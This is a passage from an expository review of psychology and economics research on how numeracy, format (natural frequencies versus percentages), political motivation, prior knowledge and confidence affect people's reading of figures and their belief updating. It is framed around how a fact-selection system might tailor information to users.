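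West and Brase repeated their experiment with 429 adults recruited online (average age 44). Depending on the condition, between 37 and 40 percent got the right answer with natural frequencies, and again almost nobody did with percentages. Among people about one standard deviation below average in numeracy, 4 of 38 got the right answer with natural frequencies. Among those about one standard deviation above average, 35 of 56 did, so more than a third still failed with the clearer format. This comparison leaves out everyone in between, so it overstates how well numeracy predicts an individual's result.

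Other changes help low scorers more. Johnson and Tubau describe an experiment in which Ayal and Beyth-Marom kept the percentages but reduced the calculation to one subtraction, such as 100 − 92 = 8. About 60 percent of people with lower numeracy and 80 percent of those with higher numeracy then gave the right answer. When the question asked for counts although the information was in percentages, only about 34 percent of the lower group succeeded, compared with 70 percent of the higher group. Matching the form of the answer to the form of the information thus cut the gap from 36 percentage points to 20. (West and Brase asked everyone to answer in counts, so they probably made their percentage version harder than it needed to be.)

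| Problem | Correct, lower numeracy | Correct, higher numeracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down's syndrome test in percentages (Chapman and Liu) | 0% | 1% | 1 |
| The same test in natural frequencies (Chapman and Liu) | 7% | 27% | 20 |
| Rare genetic conditions in natural frequencies, with a diagram (West and Brase) | 10.5% | 62.5% | 52 |
| One subtraction, answer in a different form (Ayal and Beyth-Marom) | about 34% | about 70% | 36 |
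| One subtraction, answer in the same form (Ayal and Beyth-Marom) | about 60% | about 80% | 20 |

The difficulty of the problem could explain why clearer formats widen the gap in some studies and narrow it in others. When a problem is so hard that almost everyone fails, there is no gap to close. If it becomes somewhat easier, people who are good with numbers start to solve it first, and the others catch up only when it becomes easier still. The table can't prove this, because it compares different people, different problems and different definitions of high and low numeracy. But the explanation also fits a 2013 experiment by Johnson and Tubau. When a long, complicated text gave natural frequencies, people with higher numeracy did better, but when the text was short and simple, numeracy made no significant difference. With percentages, a simpler text helped only the people with higher numeracy.

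Pictures can make a problem easier still. In the meta-analysis that Fenwick and colleagues cite, adding a visual aid to natural frequencies raised the share of correct answers from 24 to 47 percent. Johnson and Tubau report that Garcia-Retamero and colleagues found visual aids particularly helpful for people with low numeracy. In a 2021 study by Gigerenzer and colleagues, rows of small icons helped most fourth graders find the exact answer and enabled most children with dyscalculia, a learning disorder that affects arithmetic, to solve the problems too. However, Cui and colleagues mention a study in which pictures seemed to hinder people with low spatial ability.

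A clearer format also helps low scorers more than high scorers when they only have to understand a number, without combining it with others. Chapman and Liu contrast their own results with a 2007 study in which Peters and colleagues asked people to compare hospitals by their staffing. People with low numeracy understood the figures better, and chose better, when they saw the number of nurses per 100 patients than when they saw the number of patients per nurse, but the format made little difference to people with high numeracy. Someone using a health app to see how often a drug causes headaches also only has to understand a number, whereas someone who gets a positive test result from an app has to solve a Bayesian problem.

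How well a numeracy score predicts who will reach the right answer therefore depends on how the system words a fact. If the system gives a test's accuracy in percentages, the score is almost useless for this, because hardly anyone will answer correctly. If it uses natural frequencies, the score becomes informative, though a well-designed picture or simpler text may make it less informative again. A system also can't count on users to ask for the better format. West and Brase's participants rated the screening test about equally useful whichever format they had seen, although their ratings may have reflected what they thought of the test itself.

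Natural frequencies have limits too. When Ayal and Beyth-Marom had people apply figures from one group to a group of a different size, people did better when asked for a probability than when asked for a count. The number of counts needed also grows quickly as facts are added. Fenwick and colleagues quote a calculation by Hoffrage and colleagues that a full tree for 20 separate clues would contain more than two million counts. This won't be a problem for an app with room for two facts, but it could be for a doctor's software that combines dozens of findings.

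### Who should benefit, and why?

Psychologists have two main explanations for the advantage of natural frequencies, and they differ on how much low scorers should benefit. According to the ecological-rationality account, people evolved to learn from events they could count, so the mind is suited to working with counts. Natural frequencies should therefore help a wide range of people, including those who are bad at mathematics. According to the nested-sets account, natural frequencies help because they make it easier to see which groups are contained in others. Readers still have to reason about those groups, so people with more analytical ability should gain more, and any other format that makes the groups equally clear should work as well.

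Chapman and Liu, like West and Brase, found wider gaps between high and low scorers with natural frequencies, which fits the nested-sets account better than the ecological one. Sirota and colleagues found that reflection predicted success equally well whether a problem was about whole objects or arbitrary parts of objects. This also fits the nested-sets account better, since evolution would presumably have prepared people to count whole objects. But Brase, who favors the ecological account, argues that numeracy and spatial ability reflect how well a person can turn a written problem into countable cases. If he is right, the ecological account is also consistent with high scorers benefiting more, so the size of the gap can't show which account is correct. The nested-sets account also doesn't easily explain why so many people with low numeracy fail even when the groups are plain to see.

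Fenwick and colleagues argue that both accounts focus too much on format and too little on what people have learned. In their view, a person learns several methods for such problems, which may include counting cases, drawing a tree or applying Bayes' rule. Natural frequencies make one of these methods easy for beginners to use. People who have practiced a method until it is automatic should need less help from the format, and general ability tests should predict their performance less well.

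Training studies suggest that people can learn these methods. Kurzenhäuser and Hoffrage gave medical students a one-hour lesson. Almost none of the students could solve the problems beforehand. Two months later, 47 percent of those who had learned to convert percentages into natural frequencies could solve them, compared with 16 percent of those who had learned the formula. Kim and colleagues found that students who already knew the formula often did as well or better when they practiced it further, while beginners gained more from natural frequencies.

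The expertise account has less support where it goes beyond training. Fenwick and colleagues say that mathematical experts do well even with difficult percentage problems, but they base this on their own unpublished work. They also acknowledge that researchers can't yet explain how people choose among the methods they know. Training doesn't necessarily narrow the gap between people, either. Steib and colleagues tested four computer courses with 515 law and medical students. Every course helped, but students who had previously done better in mathematics generally gained more. The course that came closest to helping everyone used natural frequencies in a double tree, a diagram that divides the same group of people both by illness and by test result.

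## Does the advantage hold when the facts are politically charged?

Many people want figures about gun control or immigration to support their political side, whereas they have no such stake in a task about boxes of beads. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) argued that on political subjects numerate people use their skill selectively, mainly when it leads to an answer that suits their side, a pattern they call motivated numeracy. If they are right, a high numeracy score suggests that someone will read the results of a drug trial well, but is a bad sign for how they will read crime statistics.

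### The skin cream and the gun ban

Kahan and colleagues showed each of 1,111 American adults one table of results from an invented study. Some saw a trial of a new cream for skin rashes:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or to get worse than people who didn't. Two shortcuts make the cream look effective. One is to compare only the numbers in the top row, where 223 cream users got better and 75 got worse. The other is to compare only the numbers in the first column, where 223 people got better with the cream and 107 got better without it.

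Both shortcuts ignore the different sizes of the groups. Of the 298 people who used the cream, 223 (74.8 percent) got better, compared with 107 (83.6 percent) of the 128 who didn't use it, so patients did better without the cream. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that either shortcut would give the wrong answer. Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, so that the cream worked.

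The remaining participants saw these numbers in a study of cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns. The columns counted the cities where crime rose and those where it fell. Again, swapping the headings reversed the correct answer.

Across all the versions, 59 percent of participants got the problem wrong, more than the 50 percent expected from guessing. More numerate people did better on the skin-cream tables, though only those in about the top tenth did well, with 75 percent answering correctly. Participants' politics made no meaningful difference to how well they did on these tables.

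Only 57 percent of the most numerate tenth read the gun tables correctly, and the benefit of numeracy depended on which answer was correct. More numerate liberal Democrats did better when the table showed that the ban reduced crime, but hardly better when it showed the opposite. Conservative Republicans showed the reverse pattern. As a result, the most numerate Democrats and Republicans disagreed most about what the same table showed.

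Kahan and colleagues designed the experiment to test two explanations of public disputes about science. One is that people understand evidence poorly, and the other is that they interpret it in ways that protect their standing in their group. Under the first, the gap between the two sides should shrink as numeracy rises, but it grew, which fits the second. One person's opinion about handguns has almost no effect on crime, but that person could lose friends or work by holding an opinion their group rejects. Kahan and colleagues expect this pattern only on the few subjects where a factual belief has become a sign of group loyalty.

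In their account, almost everyone starts by reading the table with a shortcut. If the shortcut gives a welcome answer, even a numerate person stops there. If the answer is unwelcome, people have a reason to look harder, but only the numerate are likely to find the mistake. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024), a philosophical critique, objects that this process motivates people to reason but isn't motivated reasoning, because the extra effort leads them to the correct answer. On this account, numerate people go wrong when the shortcut gives a welcome but false answer, so a system could avoid the problem by presenting figures for which the shortcut gives the correct one.

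### Did other researchers find the same effect?

The early replications disagreed. *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) lists four successful ones, including a repeat by Kahan and Peters with 1,596 people and an Australian study about climate change. But *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”* (Ballarini and Sloman, 2017) found bias in how people read political data and did not find more of it among the numerate. Connor and colleagues had a similar result with 746 mostly British participants and a table about immigration policy, though they had planned to recruit 1,600.

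Kahan objected to the first of these failed replications. In an email published in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), he told the researchers that their sample differed from his in size and in how much people varied in numeracy and ideology. He and Peters argued in a 2017 reply that a fair test needs a large sample representative of ordinary Americans, and that small samples of whoever is available could miss the effect.

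This objection is reasonable because the claim concerns a difference between differences. Testing it requires enough highly numerate conservatives and enough highly numerate liberals looking at each version of the table. But the original study also had few highly numerate participants. The top tenth of its sample is about 110 people, or roughly 14 for each combination of political side and gun table.

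Persson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with an analysis registered in advance. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, report that this study had about 3,000 participants and showed no general interaction between ideology and numeracy, meaning that the effect of people's politics on their answers did not generally change with their numeracy.

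In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) also addressed the objection about who takes part by recruiting 2,355 people from AmeriSpeak, a panel that the research organization NORC selects to represent the American population. One of the original researchers confirmed beforehand that the panel was representative enough. Each participant read a table with the same numbers as in the original study, but about one of five subjects (gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes).

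Participants were right 9.3 percentage points more often when the correct answer suited their politics (95 percent confidence interval 5.2 to 13.5). More numerate people were also right more often, by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer suited their politics. The interaction predicted by motivated numeracy was practically zero (0.002, p = .94).

The results for gun control alone leaned in the opposite direction from what motivated numeracy predicts. Among people with below-median numeracy, those who saw a welcome result were right 19 percentage points more often than those who saw an unwelcome one, compared with only 2 points among people above the median. Chance could explain this contrast (p = .089), and the gun-control part of the study had only about 470 people, no more than the original study. The evidence against motivated numeracy is strongest when the five topics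 are combined.

The 9.3 points could come from prior beliefs as well as political loyalty. A conservative may misread a table favorable to a gun ban because it conflicts with what they already think about gun bans, and the same could happen with beliefs unrelated to politics. When Stagnaro and colleagues accounted for people's prior beliefs, the advantage of a politically welcome answer fell only slightly, to 8.1 points. Numeracy didn't change the effect of prior beliefs either.

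Yu and Opfer disagree on that last point. In their own experiment with 1,000 online participants, they found motivated numeracy when they classified people by their prior opinions about gun control or the cream, but not when they classified them by political outlook. This analysis was unplanned, and, puzzlingly, more numerate people were less accurate than others in the versions where crime or rashes decreased, even about the skin cream. The planned tests by Stagnaro and colleagues on a representative sample deserve more weight.

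### Reading a table is different from changing a belief

All these experiments asked people what a table showed, a question whose correct answer doesn't depend on what the reader believed beforehand. To update their beliefs, people must also combine their reading of the evidence with their prior. Someone who reads a table correctly can sensibly keep most of their old opinion because they know of ten better studies. It is also possible to misread the table and then apply Bayes' rule perfectly to the wrong likelihood ratio.

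People can also criticize evidence and still be persuaded by it. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, describe a 1987 experiment in which Kunda showed people research linking heavy coffee drinking to a disease in women. Women who drank a lot of coffee criticized the research more than others did, yet they substantially raised their estimates of their own risk. A system that recorded only their criticism would have wrongly classified the fact as unpersuasive.

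Tappin and colleagues therefore measured beliefs directly. They asked 501 American adults how likely 16 political statements were to be true. Half the statements favored Democrats and half Republicans, and half of each group were true. One true statement was that unemployment had fallen to a 17-year low under President Trump. After each answer, participants saw the word TRUE or FALSE, knowing that this signal was right two times in three. After all 16 statements, they judged each one again without being reminded of their first answer or the signal. For someone who started at 60 percent and saw TRUE, the Bayesian benchmark was 75 percent, so a second answer of 80 percent was 5 points off.

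Participants then took a seven-question CRT, including four questions that didn't involve numbers. People with higher scores tended to come closer to the benchmark. Kendall's tau, which measures how consistently two rankings agree, was −0.20 between CRT score and average deviation in percentage points. This means that, of two people, the one with the higher score would be more accurate only about 60 percent of the time.

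Tappin and colleagues also measured deviation by the ratio of a person's answer to the benchmark, and tau was then only −0.06 (p = .086). This result is less informative than the one in percentage points, because the ratio depends on how a statement is worded. If someone answers 5 percent when the benchmark is 10, they are off by a factor of two. If the statement were reversed, the same belief would be 95 percent against a benchmark of 90, and the ratio would be close to one. Neither measure shows whether high scorers differ in how much weight they give to the prior or to the signal.

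#### Were low scorers just less consistent?

When people answer the same question twice, an unusually high or low first answer tends to be followed by a more moderate one, a pattern called regression to the mean. If low scorers gave less consistent answers, they would be further from the benchmark even if they used the signals as well as anyone else.

To check, Tappin and colleagues reran the study with the signals hidden. The computer still assigned a signal to each statement, so the researchers could calculate the same deviations, but participants had nothing to learn from. High scorers were no longer closer to the benchmark, so regression to the mean can't explain the original result.

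Memory might explain part of the advantage, however. Participants had to remember up to 16 signals until the second round, and low scorers more often shifted their beliefs in the opposite direction to the signal. Tappin and colleagues suggest that future studies should ask people to confirm what each signal said and to update immediately. An app that shows a fact just before a decision relies less on memory, so high scorers might have a smaller advantage there.

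#### Did high scorers favor their own side?

In some of the results, reflective people updated closer to the benchmark than low scorers did, whether or not the signal favored their party. Low scorers moved too little after favorable signals and too much after unfavorable ones. High scorers moved further than they did after favorable signals and less far after unfavorable ones, which could be mistaken for political bias.

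Low scorers probably weren't biased against their own party. People tend to assign high initial probabilities to statements that favor their side, so inconsistent answers have more room to fall than to rise, and random variation can look like a willingness to believe the other side. Without a Bayesian benchmark, researchers could easily have mistaken high scorers' greater consistency for partisanship.

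The first study assumed everyone accepted the stated accuracy of the signals. In a second study, with 1,004 people, Tappin and colleagues said only that the signals were right more often than not. After each signal, participants estimated how often the signals were right, which the researchers used to calculate that person's benchmark. Someone who started at 70 percent and saw TRUE should have moved to about 90 percent if they thought the signals were 80 percent accurate, but only to 74 percent if they thought the signals were 55 percent accurate.

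CRT scores predicted accuracy about as well as before, with a tau of −0.18 for the difference in percentage points and −0.07 for the ratio. This time participants on average updated much less than their benchmarks implied, perhaps because they reported more confidence in the signals than they acted on. High scorers updated more than low scorers, especially after good news for their party, but the highest scorers responded almost equally to good and bad news. The advantage of reflective people therefore doesn't depend on everyone accepting the researchers' figure for the strength of the evidence.

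Tappin and colleagues' results may not extend to the subjects on which people are most loyal to their side. None of the 16 statements concerned a subject as entrenched as gun control, and a one-word signal gave participants little to argue with. In two experiments from 2006, Taber and Lodge gave people arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action. Participants who knew more about politics tended to end up with more extreme opinions. Tappin and colleagues point out that those experiments had no unbiased benchmark, so they can't show how far a fair-minded person with the same starting opinions would have moved.

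### Clearer figures can reduce political errors

If partisans rely on what they already believe because a table is hard to read, an easier table should help. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues tested this in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (2025), which reports two experiments with about 1,000 British residents each. In both, the political table was about whether support for Islamic extremism had risen or fallen in German towns with more generous rules on Muslim prayer rooms. Participants answered once from the raw counts and again with help.

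In the first experiment, the help was a paragraph that worked through the calculation and gave the resulting percentages. Accuracy rose from 53 to 63 percent, but people's errors followed their ideology almost as much as before. Gustafsson and colleagues suspect that many participants didn't read the paragraph carefully.

In the second experiment, they put the percentages in the table itself, beside the counts. They compared people with high and low scores on a questionnaire about right-wing authoritarianism, which covers attitudes to authority and tradition:

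| Authoritarianism score | Correct answer about extremism | Right from counts alone | Right with percentages added |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | It rose (suits their views) | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| High | It fell | 31.1% | 62.2% |
| Low | It fell (suits their views) | 65.8% | 86.8% |
| Low | It rose | 46.9% | 73.5% |

Among high scorers, the gap between welcome and unwelcome answers shrank from 33 points to 2. Among low scorers it shrank only from 19 to 13, though their accuracy rose for both answers. The groups had only about 40 people each, so these figures are rough. No group saw the same table twice without help, so some people may have improved just by looking again. But participants in the first experiment also had a second look, and their bias hardly changed, so the percentages probably caused most of the reduction in bias.

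The benefit seems to come from sparing readers a calculation. Gustafsson and colleagues describe an earlier study that used easier numbers but still left people to work out the proportions. Accuracy improved, but the political bias barely shrank. Percentages help here because the reader only has to compare two of them, whereas the medical-test problems required combining several.

Pictures can have a similar effect. Yu and Opfer drew each group of cities as a line of the same length, with one color for the share where crime rose and another for the share where it fell. On the first attempt, 56 percent of people answered correctly with the lines and 43 percent with the table, though 56 percent is not much better than guessing between two answers. The lines helped about equally with gun control and skin cream, so they seem to make data easier to read without specifically reducing political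 bias.

### What could a system infer from high numeracy?

The later evidence suggests that numerate people, on either side of the dispute, are the most likely to read unwelcome crime figures correctly. A system designed around the original claim, that they use their skill only when it suits them, might withhold those figures from the users best able to learn from them.

The system should still expect a smaller advantage than on neutral subjects. In the second experiment by Gustafsson and colleagues, people at least one standard deviation above average in numeracy were right 85 percent of the time about skin cream, compared with 40 percent of those at least one standard deviation below. On prayer rooms, the figures were 75 and 46 percent. The numerate group did worse on the political subject, but its errors didn't follow ideology more closely than other people's. (The test included CRT questions,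 so the advantage may come from reflection as well as skill with numbers.)

A numeracy score also doesn't predict which way a user is likely to err. To predict that, a system would need to know the user's politics, which is more sensitive information. Even then, in the study by Stagnaro and colleagues, accuracy was only about 9 points higher on average when the correct answer suited the participant's politics. Putting the relevant percentages in the table would help users on both sides without the system needing to know their politics.

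If the system stated the finding in words, for example that crime rose less often in cities with the ban, the user wouldn't have to interpret a table. Numeracy would matter less, and the user's response would depend more on their prior and on whether they trusted the source. A high numeracy score would be little help in predicting how much a committed opponent of gun control would change their view after reading that sentence.

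## How does prior knowledge change the effect of a new fact?

What that opponent already knows may be a better guide, but prior knowledge can mean three things. The opponent may have read the finding before. They may not have seen it but hold a confident opinion after reading many other studies. Or they may know how evidence about crime works, for example that cities with a ban can differ from other cities in ways that also affect crime.

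People who have already taken a finding into account shouldn't change their view when they hear it again, and people with a confident opinion should usually change theirs only a little. Knowing how the evidence works can justify a larger or smaller change, because it helps a person judge how much a fact proves and what else they need to know to interpret it.

Hefter and colleagues give an example from Germany's public health institute in which a rapid Covid test detects 80 percent of infections and gives a false alarm for 2 percent of uninfected people. If 5 people in 10,000 have the virus, a positive result means only a 2 percent chance of infection. If 1,000 in 10,000 have it, the same result means an 82 percent chance. A nurse therefore needs to know how common the virus is to interpret a positive result.

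### Why a small update can be correct

Suppose the used-car buyer has already found the warning code in the car's log and moved from 10 to 50 percent. When the assistant mentions the code, the buyer should stay at 50. An assistant that didn't know about the earlier discovery would multiply the buyer's even odds by 9 and expect an answer of 90 percent. The buyer would have followed Bayes' rule exactly, but the assistant would record a b of 0, the value for someone who ignored the evidence.

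A confident prior also justifies a small update, at least when the belief is about a quantity. Suppose two people both expect 6 percent inflation next year and then see a forecast of 4 percent. If their uncertainty and the forecast's errors both follow bell curves, the correct posterior is an average of the prior and the forecast, with

weight on the forecast = variance of the prior ÷ (variance of the prior + variance of the forecast's errors)

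Variance is the square of the standard deviation, a measure of spread. If the forecast's errors have a standard deviation of 1 point and one person's prior has a standard deviation of 3 points, the weight on the forecast is 9 ÷ 10, or 0.9, and that person should move to 4.2 percent. If the other person's prior has a standard deviation of half a point, the weight is 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or 0.2, and the other person should move only to 5.6 percent, so the two can move by different amounts without either being biased.

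The prior gets the rest of the weight, 0.1 or 0.8. This weight is a share of an average, not the exponent a, so a value below 1 here doesn't mean base-rate neglect.

### When people already know the figure

Economists have measured this share in many experiments on inflation. They ask people what inflation they expect, show a random group a published figure such as the latest inflation rate, and ask everyone again. If the figure is news to the people who see it, their second answers should depend much less on their first answers than is the case for people who weren't shown it.

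Weber, Candia and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me Something I Don’t Already Know*, compared such experiments across countries and years. The table converts some of their estimates into weights on the prior for people who saw the latest inflation rate:

| Who took part | When | Inflation at the time | Weight on the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| US households | 2018 | About 2% | 0.25 |
| US households | Late 2021 | Rising sharply | 0.75 |
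| US firms | 2019 | Low | 0.27 |
| US firms | 2023 | High | 0.48 |
| Italian firms | 2012 to 2021 | Below 1% on average | 0.55 |
| Italian firms | 2021 to 2023 | Above 5% | 0.96 |
| New Zealand firms | 2018 | Low | 0.37 |
| Uruguayan firms | 2018 to 2023 | About 8% | About 1 |

The same kind of fact had much less effect when inflation was high. The surveys differ in ways that affect the exact weights. The Uruguayan firms, for example, gave their second answer a month later, when some may have forgotten the figure. There were too few US firms to rule out chance as the reason for their change. But the large US household surveys, which used the same questions throughout, show the same pattern.

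Weber and colleagues argue that people responded less because more of them already knew the figure. Households searched online for inflation more often as prices rose, and the news covered it more. People's stated uncertainty stayed flat or rose slightly, which is evidence against the explanation that they had become more confident in their forecasts. Trust in government institutions had been declining for two decades, with a brief rise during the pandemic, so changes in trust don't fit the timing of the weaker response well.

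A survey of euro-area households in late 2022 separates knowledge from confidence more directly. Households that said they paid a lot of attention to inflation didn't respond to the information, while less attentive households gave it a weight of about 0.19, even though the two groups were almost equally uncertain beforehand. This evidence is weaker than the comparison over time, because people rated their own attention and the difference between the groups was only borderline significant (p = .061).

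An average weight can therefore combine the weights of people who already know the figure and people who don't. Suppose two thirds of people already know the inflation rate and put no weight on it when told, while everyone else puts a weight of 0.75 on it. The average weight is then 0.25, but no individual has that weight.

People's knowledge also varies from fact to fact. As US inflation rose, households' response to being told the latest inflation rate fell sharply, but their response to being told the central bank's inflation target fell less. Many had apparently learned the current rate but not the target. If a user's profile records only that they are well informed about the economy, a system could leave out a fact they don't know.

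### When people are confident in what they believe

In *The Price Is Right*, Armantier, Nelson and colleagues (2012) mainly studied how people respond to figures they don't know. Their 656 American respondents first forecast either overall inflation or the change in the prices they pay. They then guessed either how much food prices had risen over the past year or what professional forecasters expected inflation to be. Three quarters of the respondents saw the true figure, 1.39 percent for food or 1.96 percent for the forecast, and everyone gave their own forecast again.

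People whose guesses were further off changed their forecasts more. Those who had overestimated the professional forecast by 10 points lowered their own forecast of overall inflation by about 1.25 points on average. When Armantier and colleagues split people by how uncertain they were at the start, only the more uncertain half responded significantly. Bayes' rule predicts this, but the researchers couldn't tell whether people moved by the right amount. The right response to food prices, for example, depends on how much of its budget a household spends on food.

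That dependence may explain why lower-income people changed their forecasts of the prices they pay after seeing the food figure, while higher-income people did not. Food usually takes up more of a small budget, so the fact was more relevant to lower-income people. A system could easily mistake this difference in relevance for a difference in reasoning.

#### Moving a lot or not at all

Between 40 and 53 percent of the people who saw a figure in this experiment didn't change their forecast. *State-Dependent Sticky Expectations* (Eva, Lamla and Pfajfar, 2025), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, examines this more closely in trials with about 1,600 Americans in December 2022 and 3,100 Germans in July 2023. Some participants saw only the average professional forecast of inflation, and others saw it with a narrow or a wide range around it. For the Americans, the average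 was 3.7 percent, the narrow range was 2.9 to 4.8 percent, and the wide range was 1.7 to 7.1 percent.

| What people saw | Americans who changed their forecast | Germans who changed their forecast |
|---|---|---|
| No new information | 24% | 38% |
| A figure about population growth | 32% | 39% |
| Forecast with a wide range | 45% | 70% |
| Forecast with a narrow range | 62% | 77% |
| Forecast alone | 63% | 70% |

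The narrow range led more people to change their forecast, but those who changed it moved about as far with either range. Among Americans, the weight they put on their prior was 0.19 with the narrow range and 0.13 with the wide one. Among Germans, it was 0.17 and 0.18. These comparisons are less reliable than the ones in the table, because people who change their forecast after seeing a wide range may differ from those who change it only after seeing a narrow one.

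Of the Americans who saw the wide range, 55 percent did not change their estimates, and most of the others moved nearly all the way to the forecast. Under Bayes' rule, everyone should move at least slightly after a relevant new fact, and further if the fact is more precise. A system that modeled people this way would predict a moderate change for each of these Americans. For a user close to a decision threshold, the system would need to predict whether they will move at all.

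The two ranges also came from the same set of forecasts. The wide one ran from the lowest forecast to the highest, and the narrow one covered the middle 60 percent. Someone who knew how such surveys work would realize that a full range is always wider and see little difference in the strength of the evidence. Some of the difference in responses may therefore arise because people lacked the third kind of knowledge.

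Eva and colleagues also found that confident people relied more on their priors, but the difference was clear only in the United States. Among Americans who saw the forecast alone, the weight on the prior was about 0.72 for those more certain of their first answer and 0.39 for those less certain. The German weights were nearly equal, at 0.35 and 0.33, although less certain Germans were more likely to change their answer at all.

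The US weights are rough because the statistical method discounts unusual answers. When most people don't change their answers, it can discount those who do. For example, it gives a weight on the prior of 0.95 for all Americans who saw the wide range. Averaging a weight of 1 for the 55 percent who didn't change their answers and 0.13 for the 45 percent who did gives only about 0.61.

People who had heard news about inflation did not necessarily know the forecast. Americans who had recently heard such news hardly responded to the forecast when it gave a wide range, but when it gave a narrow range, they responded about as much as people who had heard no such news.

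#### When confidence should make no difference

People who are more confident in their estimate of a quantity, such as next year's inflation, should update it less, but confidence can be irrelevant to how much they should update on a claim that is either true or false. Suppose one person is certain that half the squares in a grid are white, and another thinks it equally likely that 20 percent or 80 percent are white. Both should say that a randomly chosen square has a 50 percent chance of being white. If a test that is right 80 percent of the time then indicates that the square is white, both should say 80 percent.

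For the uncertain person, the answer would be 50 percent if 20 percent of the squares were white and about 94 percent if 80 percent were. The test result also raises the probability that 80 percent are white to 68 percent. The average of the two answers, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.32 × 50 + 0.68 × 94, which is again 80 percent.

Chan, Charness and colleagues (2025), in *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, ran this kind of experiment with 118 students. In some rounds they saw a grid of squares for a quarter of a second, and in others they had up to 30 seconds, enough time to count the squares. They estimated the chance that a randomly chosen square was white, then estimated it again after receiving a test result that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time.

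After the longer look, the weight students put on the prior (the exponent a) rose from 0.76 to 0.88, and the weight they put on the test result (b) fell from 0.35 to 0.24. With a 20 percent prior and a result of white from the more accurate test, the correct answer is 50 percent. The estimated weights imply an answer of about 36 percent after a brief look and 29 percent after a long one, so confidence made students underreact more. About a third of the students never changed their estimates in the rounds with the longer look.

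Most of the students agreed in a questionnaire that they should respond less to the test when they were more confident. They may have applied a rule that works for quantities to a problem where it doesn't. But they always did the brief rounds first, so tiredness or boredom could explain some of the change. Counting the squares may also have made the prior easier to keep in mind, apart from any effect on confidence.

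A system couldn't solve this by asking users how sure they are. In the brief rounds, the great majority of students overestimated how accurate their priors were. In a direct comparison, students' stated confidence was also not significantly related to whether they updated too much or too little. Chan and colleagues found an effect of confidence only when they used the viewing time to isolate it.

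### Do experts update better?

Expertise might help people see what a fact implies. In an experiment by Armantier and colleagues, college graduates and non-graduates both changed their forecasts of overall inflation after seeing the professional forecast, but only the graduates also applied it to the prices they pay themselves. Armantier and colleagues suggest that making this connection takes some sophistication, though graduates differ from non-graduates in many ways besides their knowledge of economics.

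Hefter and colleagues tested more directly whether expertise brings people closer to Bayes' rule. They compared 30 physicians with 56 psychology and medical students on eight medical-test problems. On average, the physicians were correct about 23 percent of the time and the students about 17 percent. The physicians scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on the researchers' measure, which also takes confidence into account. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.23 to 0.66, so the physicians could have been slightly worse than the students or considerably better.

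The psychology students were also hard to outperform, because they learn statistics. The problems stated how common each disease was, so physicians gained nothing from already knowing it. In a clinic, that knowledge could give physicians a much better prior than a student's, even if they were no better at combining a prior with a test result.

Senior physicians and specialists were right about 29 percent of the time, and residents, who are still in training, about 13 percent. The seniors' combined score was 0.79 standard deviations higher. But there were only 19 seniors and 11 residents, so the confidence interval for that difference runs from 0.01, which is almost no difference, to 1.55, which is a very large one. The researchers also tested only for a difference in the direction they expected, which makes a significant result easier to get.

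If the advantage is real, experience with misleading test results may have taught the senior physicians to consider how rare a disease is. Hospitals may also be more likely to promote more numerate doctors. Promotion of more reflective doctors is an unlikely explanation, because the two groups had the same average score on the CRT.

Even the senior physicians got most of the problems wrong, and people with higher CRT scores did only slightly better than others. Neither a medical degree nor a high CRT score is therefore enough to assume that someone will interpret a test result correctly. The difference between experts and beginners might have been clearer if the problems had used natural frequencies instead of percentages.

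### Which kind of knowledge matters most to a selector?

For a system choosing facts, the most useful information about a user is which facts they already know. If a user knows a fact and has already taken it into account, repeating it changes nothing, however numerate or open-minded they are. The user's confidence is less useful because it is harder to measure and its effects vary more between studies. The evidence that expertise improves updating is too limited to justify giving experts different facts, although experts are more likely to know many of the facts already.

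This knowledge probably matters more than numeracy when the user only has to interpret a single published figure. Armantier and colleagues gave people seven questions, most of them numerical, and found no conclusive difference in updating between people with perfect scores and everyone else. If anything, those with perfect scores updated less after seeing the professional forecast, perhaps because they tended to be less uncertain beforehand. Numeracy can matter more when a user has to combine several figures, as with a medical test, because someone who has seen all the figures before may still not know what they imply together.

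Numeracy is also simpler to record than prior knowledge. A single score might remain useful for years, but a record of what someone knows needs an entry for every fact and can quickly go out of date. Between 2018 and late 2021, American households went from relying mostly on the inflation figure they were shown to relying mostly on what they already believed. Weber and colleagues found no clear differences in this change by age, education, sex or political party. A system that had profiled a household in 2018 would have needed to account for inflation being in the news.

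## When do differences between users change which fact is best to tell?

A user profile improves fact selection only when it changes which fact the system tells that user. Two people with very different beliefs can still need the same fact, so the system has to work out how useful each fact would be to each person.

Suppose 1 percent of people have an illness. A test for it is positive in 80 percent of ill people and 10 percent of healthy people, and a user of a health app has just tested positive. Treatment raises an ill person's well-being by 0.75 units and lowers a healthy person's by 0.25. Its expected benefit is therefore the user's true probability of illness minus 0.25, which is positive only if that probability is above 25 percent.

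The positive test has a likelihood ratio of 8. A Bayesian user updates the odds from 1:99 to 8:99, a probability of 7.5 percent, and declines treatment. Another user neglects the base rate, with a = 0.4 and b = 1. Raising 1/99 to the power 0.4 gives 0.159, and multiplying by 8 gives odds of 1.27, a probability of 56 percent. This user accepts treatment, at an expected loss of 0.175.

The app can show only one more fact. Fact A restates the numbers as natural frequencies. Out of 1,000 people, 8 of the 10 who are ill test positive, and so do 99 of the 990 who are healthy. We assume for now that Fact A corrects anyone who has misjudged the test. Fact B is whether the user's blood contains a marker found in 50 percent of ill people and 10 percent of healthy people.

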